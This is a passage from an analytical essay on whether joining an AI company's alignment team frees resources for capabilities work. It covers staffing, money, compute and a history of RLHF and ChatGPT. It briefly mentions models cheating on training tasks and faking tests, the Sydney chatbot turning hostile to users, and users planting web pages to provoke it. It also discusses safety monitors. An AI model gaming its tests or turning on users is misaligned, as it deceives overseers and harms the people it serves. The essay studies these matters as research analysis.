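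The third row shows a different danger. Her joining freed nobody to work on capabilities, but the company could later move her to capabilities because she was already on staff. This is a good reason to ask, before joining an alignment team, how long it is likely to last. She can also avoid the move by resigning, as many of OpenAI's safety researchers did in 2024. The example is harsher than any known case, since no company is known to have moved a whole alignment team to capabilities.

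Moves into alignment have the same limitation as evidence. OpenAI redirected researchers to alignment in 2026, which shows that they could do at least some of the work, but not that each extra alignment researcher already at the company would have meant redirecting one fewer.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be a company's internal headcount plan, which sets how many people each team may employ. If managers can use an unfilled alignment post for capabilities, an alignment hire may take a post away from capabilities. If the company reserves that post for alignment, leaving it empty adds nobody to capabilities. The plan would not show whether managers lend each other staff informally, so an investigator would also need transfer records, or at least a monthly list of who worked on which project.

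An investigator could also look at alignment jobs that stayed vacant for six months and see who did the work in the meantime. But companies fill their most urgent vacancies first, so the jobs that stay open will often be for work the company cares less about. Studying them would make alignment researchers look harder to replace than they usually are.

Sudden departures avoid much of this problem if they happen for reasons unrelated to the work, such as an illness or a refused visa. Labour economists have used the unexpected deaths of employees to study how easily firms replace people. Suppose several companies share anonymous records on 40 small alignment teams, 20 of which unexpectedly lost one member. Six months later, the capabilities groups next to those 20 teams have each lost an average of 0.3 of a researcher, after counting anyone hired to fill the gap, while the groups next to the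 other 20 teams have lost 0.1. Each departure from alignment therefore reduced the neighbouring capabilities group by an average of 0.2 of a researcher.

If losing an alignment researcher takes 0.2 of a researcher from capabilities, hiring one who prevents such a gap should free about 0.2 of a researcher for capabilities. In the earlier model, where *r* is the share of freed capacity that goes to capabilities, *p* × *r* is then 0.2. If the companies got the missing person's work done in 80 per cent of cases, *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.25. The same records would show how much later the work was finished, and an independent team could judge whether the work was worse.

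The departures of 2020 and 2024 are the closest cases to this in the public record, but they are poor substitutes. In 2020 OpenAI's head of interpretability left with colleagues to found a competitor. In 2024 both leaders of Superalignment resigned, one of them after a long disagreement about the company's priorities. OpenAI lost people who could have run the work as well as those who did it, and its leaders may have changed their minds about how much of it they wanted. One engineer leaving an ordinary applied alignment team would cause much less disruption. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Those dismissals also left gaps, and OpenAI's managers can follow the effects, but outsiders mostly can't.

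No published study seems to have used headcount plans, vacancies or sudden departures to measure how alignment hiring affects capabilities at an AI company. Outsiders could start by extending Hilton's check of seven people. They could list everyone who authored an alignment paper at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2022, then ask each of them what they work on now, who took over their old projects and whether they chose to move. The answers would give a reasonable count of moves in place of a handful of news stories, but they would not show what the company would have done without each person.

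Companies could answer the question much better, and could publish their staffing numbers without naming anyone. They would need to do so soon, because staff records are becoming a worse guide to who does the work. If a company fills an empty alignment post with AI agents, the records show no transfer from capabilities, but the agents may use computing power that would otherwise have gone to a capabilities team.

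## Where freed staff, money and computing power go

The third premise of the fungibility argument is that any resources a safety-motivated researcher frees go to capabilities work. She might free money, computing power or other people's time, and some of these speed up a company's research more than others.

### Money

The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, a rate of about $13.4 billion a year. OpenAI doesn't publish what it spends on alignment, so any comparison has to start from headcount. If each of the roughly 200 people working on safety there in 2026 costs the company $1 million a year, together they cost $200 million, or about 1.5 per cent of the 2025 rate. Total research spending has probably grown since, which would make the share smaller, but counting the computing power that safety staff use could make it several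 times larger.

At the 2025 rate, OpenAI spends $1 million on research about every 40 minutes. If a researcher accepts $100,000 a year less than an equally good replacement would, the savings cover about four minutes of research a year. If all 200 safety staff worked unpaid, the savings would cover about five and a half days. The person who proposed the profit-seeking model therefore doesn't think the freed money is very important, though it could matter more as safety budgets grow.

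A small budget doesn't show that a particular job does more good than harm. If the safety gain is zero, even four minutes' worth of extra spending makes the total negative, but that amount is too small to base a career decision on.

Some of the freed money may also stay in alignment. Studies of foreign aid and earmarked grants have measured how much of the money adds to spending on its intended purpose, with mixed results. *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu and colleagues, 2010) estimates that governments cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. Aid to non-governmental organisations didn't have this effect. *Do federal grants boost school spending?* (Gordon, 2004) found that federal grants to American schools with many poor pupils at first raised school spending by about as much as the grant, but within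 about three years local governments had cut their own contributions enough to offset most of the increase.

Van de Sijpe's *Is foreign aid fungible?* (2013) found that technical cooperation, which includes sending experts and training staff, displaced little of a government's own spending on health and education. Of these cases, technical cooperation is the most similar to a researcher joining an AI company to do a particular job.

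An AI company can probably move money faster than a government. A few executives control the whole budget, and they don't need a legislature's approval to change it. For example, OpenAI reviewed the Superalignment team's computing budget every quarter. A donor can also threaten to stop giving if the recipient cuts its own spending, but an ordinary employee can't make a similar threat very effectively. However, a company that fixes each team's headcount for the year may not move the money until the next plan.

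### Computing power

Alignment work usually takes computing power away from capabilities. A researcher who trains ten versions of a model to find out which ones cheat uses chips that another team wanted. If nobody else would have done the work, she leaves capabilities teams with fewer chips. If a replacement would have run the same experiments, she doesn't change how many chips those teams have. She frees chips only if she uses fewer than the person or system that would have replaced her.

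Alignment and capabilities researchers compete directly for chips because both run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training runs of models it released.

OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, and the company says it won't bill customers for this. At that rate, if a company monitors work that uses 30 units of computing power, the monitoring uses another 6. A researcher who halves that frees 3 units, which the company could use for capabilities or to monitor work it hadn't covered before.

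OpenAI's security restrictions on its Astra model give some idea of where freed computing power goes. In August 2026, the company moved Astra into more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

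These percentages have different bases. If Astra-class models had been using 22.5 of every 100 chips, their use fell by 13.3 chips and other models' use rose by the same number. If they had been using 40, their use fell by 23.7 and other models' use rose by only 10.3. Either way, OpenAI quickly reassigned many of the chips. Constantin reported that OpenAI was also running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards, so not all of the reassigned chips went to capabilities work.

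### Five per cent of the staff or five per cent of the year

A safety researcher at an AI company argued in an online discussion that capabilities progress depends more on serial time than on resources. Serial time is the time a project takes because some steps can't start until others finish. For example, a team has to wait for a training run to end before it can study the result and plan the next one, however many people it employs.

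The researcher had the impression that capabilities staff hate it when a safety review delays their release. They mind much less if alignment takes 5 per cent of the computing power, and less still if a separate alignment team does good work without getting in their way. On this view, taking 5 per cent of a company's resources slows capabilities far less than a 5 per cent delay would.

If losing a few people slows capabilities work only slightly, gaining a few should speed it up only slightly. Suppose research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and a company with 1,000 capabilities researchers gets ten more because safety-motivated people took alignment jobs. Its research speed rises by about 0.5 per cent (√(1,010/1,000) ≈ 1.005). That saves 1.8 days in a year, or about four and a half hours for each extra person.

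The square root is only an assumption. It means that research speed grows with the number of researchers raised to a power *x* of 0.5, and published models of research give values of *x* on either side of that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses labour's share of American research spending, about 70 per cent, to estimate how much research effort depends on people's thinking. Multiplying this by the paper's exponent for total effort, 3/4, gives an *x* of about 0.53. The exponent is below 1 because people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

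Cunningham and colleagues show why a spending share can be used in place of the exponent. Suppose a company spends $300 million on research, including $100 million on staff. Hiring 1 per cent more staff costs $1 million, or a third of 1 per cent of the budget. If the company has divided its budget well, the last million spent on staff buys as much research effort as the last million on chips. The extra staff therefore raise total effort by about a third of 1 per cent.

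Chips take up a much larger share of the budget at AI companies than in most research. The same paper cites a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that staff make up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. That makes *x* about 0.33, or 0.25 after allowing for duplicated effort.

| Assumption | *x* | Days saved in a year by adding 10 people to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments limit progress completely | 0 | 0 |
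| Staff are a third of costs, with duplicated effort | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Staff are a third of costs | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| Square root | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Staff are 70 per cent of costs, with duplicated effort | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Speed grows in proportion to staff | 1 | 3.7 |

Even if speed grew in full proportion to staff, ten average researchers would save less than four days a year. This assumes that every alignment hire frees a whole capabilities researcher. If each frees a fifth of one, as in the example of sudden departures, the figures in the last column fall to a fifth of their values.

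The top row of the table comes from a dispute about whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In their basic model it was 2.58, meaning that researchers can replace a lot of computing power. When they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models, the estimate fell to about zero, meaning that extra researchers add almost nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

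Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and say it isn't obvious which model is right. They also had to assume, from a report about OpenAI in 2024, that companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The later estimate that 90 per cent went to experiments is very different, although the two may not define training in the same way. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

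The same arithmetic partly supports the claim about 5 per cent. With *x* at 0.5, taking away 5 per cent of the staff slows research by 2.5 per cent, a loss of 9 days in a year, compared with 18 days for a 5 per cent delay. But if a company takes away 5 per cent of both staff and chips, and total effort has an exponent of 3/4, research slows by 3.8 per cent and loses 14 days, which is not much better than the delay. The claim is strongest when alignment takes only one of the two resources.

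Alignment research may also depend on serial time. Some people who worry about speeding up AI argue that a team four times as large won't solve alignment in a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer tends to start a separate line of research. If they are right, more alignment staff can't easily make up for lost days, so each day saved by capabilities researchers is more harmful, and adding one more person to alignment work helps less. The time lost is still small unless the freed people are unusual or work on something unusually important.

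### The best researchers and the tightest bottlenecks

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) measures labour by counting the people in jobs relevant to AI research, as many economic models do, so it gives an outstanding researcher the same weight as anyone else. If 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers produce half its progress, each of them accounts for 2.5 per cent, or about nine days of progress a year, whereas one extra person adds about four and a half hours under the square-root rule. Letting one of the 20 stay in capabilities could therefore do more harm than freeing several dozen of their colleagues for capabilities work.

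Companies have a reason not to move their best people to routine alignment work. When an alignment team needs an engineer to make training tasks harder to cheat on, managers will usually send somebody they can spare. An emergency might be different, since OpenAI would have wanted some of its best people working on the problems behind the Hugging Face incident.

Freed staff might also go to whatever work is slowing everyone else down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so doing more of one adds less and less unless the others increase too. Suppose 20 people maintain the system that runs large training jobs, and the whole company spends a tenth of the year waiting for them. One more engineer might make that team 5 per cent faster, which would save the company 1.7 days a year, nearly the effect of ten average researchers.

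If moving an ordinary engineer could relieve a major bottleneck, the company would probably have done it already. Bottlenecks that persist tend to require rare skills or more chips. So a freed researcher makes a large difference only if she has the rare skill needed, or if managers have been slow to notice the problem.

### When AI agents do much of the research

OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web. A freed researcher may therefore bring several agents' worth of work with her, but her colleagues have agents too. If agents double everyone's output, adding ten people to 1,000 still adds only 1 per cent to the total.

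Those agents also need chips. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An extra person running agents may leave fewer chips for other people's experiments. Running more agents can also duplicate work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three groups of AI research agents working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than a single group did. But they used three times as much computing for the agents, cost about $280 instead of $92, and repeated some of one another's experiments.

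Agents make human time less valuable on tasks they can finish alone, but they can make it more valuable on the remaining tasks. OpenAI said that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If agents often have to stop and wait for a person, a researcher who supervises them well may add more than an average share of progress until the agents no longer need supervision.

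If AI is starting to improve itself, a small gain in speed might matter more, because more progress would fit into the days gained and losing those days would perhaps do more harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or chips if each one-point gain on a common capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Their rough estimate since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent, and rising. Even above that threshold, a company that gets a two-day head start would still reach each later stage only about two days sooner, because it would follow the same accelerating path from an earlier start.

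### Work that never delays a release

A critic in the online discussion about serial time objected that the argument proves too much. If alignment staff never slow the release schedule, the critic said, the company is spending a small part of its budget on good publicity that protects its capabilities research, rather than making a real concession to safety. The critic thought this was supported by the end of the Superalignment team, which had a claim on enough computing power to affect the schedule.

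The researcher replied that both sides can gain from a trade while giving up little. Capabilities teams lose some chips and salary money and grumble about it. Alignment teams can hire many good people, and the company gets some credit for their work. If the work is good, it is worth giving the company a little extra goodwill. A company that only wanted to be liked would probably gain more goodwill by spending the money on curing a disease. The researcher also thought that breaking the Superalignment pledge had hurt OpenAI's reputation more than making it had helped, and blamed the dispute over Sam Altman's removal for the change.

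This answers the claim that work has to hurt the company to be worth doing but, as the researcher accepted, it doesn't show that the work is good. Useless alignment research takes just as little from the capabilities teams and brings the company much the same publicity. A company's tolerance of an alignment team is therefore weak evidence for or against the team's value.

The critic's premise has also become less true of OpenAI. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment problems, and according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, its stricter safety requirements are slowing releases. Delays like these can outweigh any plausible effect of freed staff. Under the square-root rule, a company with 1,000 capabilities researchers would need about 80 more for a year to make up for a complete two-week stoppage. OpenAI's two-week pause stopped only some of its research.

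However, if a company stops training until its safeguards are ready, alignment staff can also shorten the delay. Suppose a training run can't restart until a new monitor works, and an extra researcher gets it working two days sooner. Capabilities work gains two days, about ten times what it would gain if she freed one average colleague for a year. That gain is a by-product of the alignment work, so it counts only if her replacement would have taken longer.

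## Human-feedback training and ChatGPT as a test of the argument

RLHF is the best-documented case of alignment work that became commercially important. Safety-motivated researchers at OpenAI began developing it in 2017, years before it brought in much money. The company later used it to train ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment in AI. People debating the question can therefore argue about actual models and dates, but they still disagree about whether somebody else would have done the work and how much it sped up AI.

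### From Atari games to ChatGPT

When Christiano arrived at OpenAI, most machine-learning researchers he knew thought that training AI on people's judgements would cost too much, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it. He wanted to show that it was affordable and then move on to harder methods, such as debate. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he considered having a program supply the feedback in the first demonstration, but his manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use people straight away.

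The early experiments trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, a colleague who wanted to work on debate after RLHF, built a larger group to try RLHF on language models. After Irving moved to DeepMind, Christiano ran the group, which trained a model to summarise text so well that the method looked ready for products. Some members of the group began applying RLHF to the models OpenAI sold, which led to InstructGPT.

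ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet to answer questions. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning and mostly worked on reinforcement learning, was developing it in 2021. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. A member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, commenting on Ngo's history, recalled telling the people involved at the time that this was a bad theory of how the work would help.

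Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training, and ChatGPT left out the browsing, which was unreliable. Ngo is relying on his memory and an unnamed colleague, but InstructGPT's role in ChatGPT's development is well documented.

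### The InstructGPT result

The finding that people preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger has become part of the dispute, so the identity of the larger model matters.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers used supervised training to make GPT-3 imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and the researchers used these rankings to train the supervised model further with RLHF.

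The researchers did this for models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 got a few worked examples with each request. At the largest size, they chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and over GPT-3 with worked examples 71 per cent of the time.

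The model that lost to the small InstructGPT therefore had no supervised training. The researchers also built a supervised version with 175 billion parameters, but they used it as a baseline, recording how often raters preferred each of the other models to it. *What just happened?* mistakes this baseline for the losing model. Ngo then uses the result against Christiano's view that ChatGPT would have done about as well with supervised training alone. The result can't settle that, because plain GPT-3 had neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning from human feedback.

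Other results in the paper give Ngo some support. Raters preferred the supervised models to GPT-3 with worked examples, and preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning to both. RLHF therefore improved on supervised training, though not necessarily by as much as making a model 100 times larger would.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, suggested to Ngo that even the original comparison probably overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because the model had learned to please the kind of people who then judged it. Ngo accepted that correcting for this might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for the problem by hiring a separate group of raters who had produced no training data. Those raters preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did, but both groups came from the same suppliers.

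The paper concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones, because the extra training needed so little computing power. This advice came from OpenAI's alignment team, but a company with no interest in safety could also have acted on it.

The training also had safety benefits. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it was more obedient to users with bad intentions. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

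### Would supervised training have been enough?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF still had little effect on what AI companies earned and that simpler methods could have fixed most of the obvious faults. He also expected safety research in general to account for only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people did it and they weren't trying to speed up capabilities.

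Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this, because he saw RLHF as nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a chatbot that anyone could easily use, at a time when the public had no idea how good language models had become. He also thought a version trained on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

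Christiano's main evidence came from two models that OpenAI offered to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003, the newer model, with reinforcement learning against a reward model, as in InstructGPT, and had trained text-davinci-002 without it. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better.

The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI seems to have trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers from its models that people had rated most highly. If RLHF means training a model to produce answers that people rate highly, both models had it, and the comparison measures only what the reward model and reinforcement learning added. The two may also have differed in other ways, such as their pretraining data. One commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, then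 found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and became hostile towards some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney showed what the next best method after RLHF would produce, and that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't.

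But this was a guess about Microsoft's training, and Sydney may have had poor training data. A commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages to provoke it. Habryka agreed that bad data was a plausible explanation, but he offered to bet that even after more supervised training, Sydney would still have far worse failures than ChatGPT.

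Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. This would reconcile the two comparisons, since tests of ordinary tasks mostly measure typical answers, while Sydney became famous for its worst answers. It would also mean that Christiano underrated RLHF's commercial value. A chatbot without RLHF could probably have amazed people in November 2022, but a large company would have found it harder to keep online.

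### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was worth about as much to capabilities research as $10 billion of extra investment, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Christiano found the figure totally unreasonable at first, so Habryka set out his assumptions.

Habryka guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023. He thought the total might vary by half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. On these guesses, successes like ChatGPT accounted for between $50 billion and $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was between 8 and 20 per cent of that. He thought this share was about right for the most successful AI product in years.

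Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. An extra $10 billion would increase a total of $200 billion to $500 billion by 2 to 5 per cent, which he was probably happy to accept. He estimated that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks.

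Habryka expected a larger speedup because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go much more directly into building artificial general intelligence than most AI investment does. He guessed that each of these dollars would speed up progress three to five times as much as an average one. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far more intense, and estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

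| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Would others have developed RLHF anyway? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Not necessarily |
| Would supervised training have served ChatGPT about as well? | Yes | No |
| How much sooner did releasing ChatGPT bring powerful AI? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| How much of that came from RLHF? | Little | At least half |

The totals are uncertain. One commenter thought Habryka had greatly overestimated what the large technology companies could invest. If four of them each spent $50 billion in a year, with a third going to staff at $300,000 per person, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the large companies combined. With the $100 billion that Habryka assumed for start-ups, the total is $150 billion, of which $10 billion is nearly 7 per cent. A smaller total makes ChatGPT look more important,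 unless the $10 billion was also too high.

Christiano also objected that if people gave every important event this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He later noticed that this was partly wrong. If a hundred independent events can each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, many cancel out, and the total typically varies by only about $100 billion (√100 × $10 billion). Effects can also overlap. If ChatGPT needed RLHF, a chat window and free access to succeed, taking away any one of them would have prevented the whole success. Christiano's list of other causes therefore doesn't show that RLHF's effect was small. To show that, he needs his claim that supervised training would have worked about as well.

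If RLHF accounted for at least half of Habryka's figure of 8 to 16 weeks, it brought powerful AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days. He placed himself among the hundred people who had sped AI up most in those years, but outside the top ten. Habryka's figure is for a method and Christiano's is for one person, so the two would be compatible if Christiano's work accounted for about a tenth of RLHF's effect and other people would have supplied the rest.

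Both men thought other effects might matter more than the number of weeks. Habryka worried more that Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AI companies, were now competing to build artificial general intelligence, and that regulation would be harder to pass. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a sudden run of impressive AI products might lead the public to favour regulation. Christiano thought that alerting the world to AI a little earlier might even have been good.

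He also expected that most of any delay from avoiding RLHF would have been lost later, because people would have kept underestimating language models and then invested faster once they saw their mistake. Ngo objects that safety-minded people have used this kind of argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold AI back later. A commenter on his history defended a narrower version, in which starting sooner brings dangerous systems sooner but with less hardware available, so companies pass through the dangerous stage more slowly. In an invented example, an early start might move that stage from 2034 to 2032 but lengthen it from six months to nine. Someone who expects the most useful safety research to happen during that stage could reasonably prefer the early start.

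### Who else would have built it?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might well have avoided the work if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at other companies that had no close connection to Christiano or his colleagues.

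Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018, traces how people took the method to other companies. DeepMind was then mostly interested in agents that learned in games and virtual worlds. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the world it described. Irving arrived from OpenAI, which he knew had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He argued that text contains much of what people have learned from living in the world. In 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

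Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper presented the work as an improvement in alignment, but Ngo says it was also important for the later development of Gemini. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI. In its first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, the company set out to train an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and in a second paper it used RLHF to do so. Ngo objects that Anthropic had to invent an assistant before it could align one, and that this work led to Claude, the model it now sells. Amodei has said in an interview that Anthropic had a usable version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race.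 Ngo gives the company credit for holding it back.

OpenAI therefore had at least two potential replacements in 2022. If it had abandoned ChatGPT that autumn, a similar chatbot would probably have appeared within a year or so, which supports Christiano's argument. But people from OpenAI's early safety work had led or founded both efforts, so neither passes Habryka's test. Without that early work, Sparrow and Claude might have come later or taken another form. A single researcher who turned down a place on the ChatGPT team would have changed very little, but the whole group could have changed a good deal by never starting the early work. Ngo had this case in mind when he proposed that people decide as if choosing for many others.

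There is also evidence of independent work, which neither man used in the exchange. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier studies that used human feedback as a reward for systems that translate or hold conversations, several of them by people outside OpenAI. Other researchers had also trained language models to follow instructions on collections of standard language tasks. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, the resulting models did no better on real customers' requests than GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and slightly worse than GPT-3 after supervised training on the contractors' answers. So the ingredients of RLHF were widely known, and other people were already working on the problem it solved. They would probably have developed something like RLHF, but nobody can say whether it would have taken them one year or four.

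How much of the speed-up the early researchers caused depends on how much later others would have developed RLHF without them. Suppose RLHF brought powerful AI forward by six weeks through ChatGPT, and each year's delay in developing the method would have reduced that speed-up by two weeks. If others would have had RLHF ready one year later, the early researchers caused two weeks of the speed-up. If others would have had it ready three or more years later, the early researchers caused all six weeks.

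### What the early start gained for safety

The same delay determines how much alignment research gained from having RLHF early. In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano said the objection he found most compelling was that most of the work meant to follow RLHF didn't go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results with models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. The researchers could therefore have worked on methods better suited to small models while they waited for companies to develop RLHF.

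Sam Marks replied to Ngo that starting with RLHF was still good science, because researchers who went straight to debate could not have told whether a success came from the debating or just from the human ratings that debate also uses. Marks thought most of Christiano's arguments looked solid in retrospect. He said he might rethink his own career if alignment work like Christiano's had made things worse, but he wanted a more careful account of the benefits than Ngo had given. Ngo answered that this would require evaluating counterfactuals of a kind he doesn't think anyone can evaluate reliably.

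Ngo said a commenter had moved him a bit towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. The commenter showed him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic people in the field, had praised OpenAI's paper on summarising text. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had predicted that training too hard against a reward model would eventually make the summaries worse, and had measured when this happened. Ngo still distrusts Christiano's retrospective, partly because it ignored the InstructGPT result and did not originally mention ChatGPT.

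Christiano corrected one part of the history, telling Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Amodei had led that work, arguing in part that alignment research needed stronger models. Ngo understands that Irving supported him. In 2023 Christiano had said that the best argument that the safety community had done harm was its part in training language models, not its work on RLHF. He returned to OpenAI in 2026 as a member of its nonprofit board, and the OpenAI Foundation's announcement credited him with "foundational work" on RLHF. Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026) discusses the risk of losing control of AI but not the dispute.

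### Did RLHF free anyone for capabilities work?

In the earlier model, Christiano's account implies a *p* close to 1, because the company would have got RLHF without his team. Much of the by-product would then have arrived anyway, as would most of the safety benefit, except for the value of starting early. Habryka's account implies a lower *p* and a much larger by-product.

Neither account shows that RLHF researchers freed anyone to work on capabilities. For most of the period from 2017 to 2020, companies had little commercial reason to want the method for language models. If Christiano's team had not existed, OpenAI would probably not have moved capabilities researchers to its work. The fungibility argument holds only if someone else would otherwise have been doing the RLHF work, and by Christiano's account that person would have started only later, when it was profitable.

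The team may have freed some capacity at that later point, because the people who built ChatGPT did not have to work out the method themselves. Suppose this saved the work of five people for a year. OpenAI had roughly 100 capabilities researchers in 2022, so under the square-root rule five more would have made its research about 2.5 per cent faster and saved nine days. That is not trivial for a single company, but the figure of five people is invented. None of the participants has said how much work this saved the ChatGPT team, or what the team did with the time.

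WebGPT raises a different worry. Hilton, Wu and Saunders worked directly on this predecessor of ChatGPT, which they or their colleagues regarded as alignment work. Schulman might otherwise have staffed the project with capabilities researchers, in which case they freed those researchers for other work, or had to run it with a smaller team, in which case they helped ChatGPT arrive sooner. Ngo's history does not record whom he would have asked instead.

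## Does aligning today's products make later systems safer?

The fourth premise of the fungibility argument is that the added capabilities work does more harm than the researcher's alignment work does good. How much good she does depends largely on what outlasts the model she works on. AI companies replace their models within months, and people who worry about catastrophe mostly expect it from systems more powerful than today's. Stopping this year's coding model from faking its tests reduces that risk only if she leaves behind a method that works on later systems, or a model people can trust to help build them.

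In the earlier mixed example, her work was worth 10 units of safety, a replacement's was worth 6, and the company had an 80 per cent chance of getting the work done without her. Suppose a tenth of each value comes from the current model, and the rest depends on *t*, the share of the work's possible long-term value that carries over to later systems. Then *a* = 1 + 9*t* and *a′* = 0.6 + 5.4*t*, which gives:

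Safety gain = *a* − 0.8*a′* = 0.52 + 4.68*t*

The safety gain ranges from about 0.5 if nothing carries over to 5.2, as in the earlier example, if everything does. The capabilities gain is 2.4 regardless of *t*. So if one unit of safety cancels one unit of capabilities, the job does net good only when *t* is above about 0.4.

### The case that it carries over

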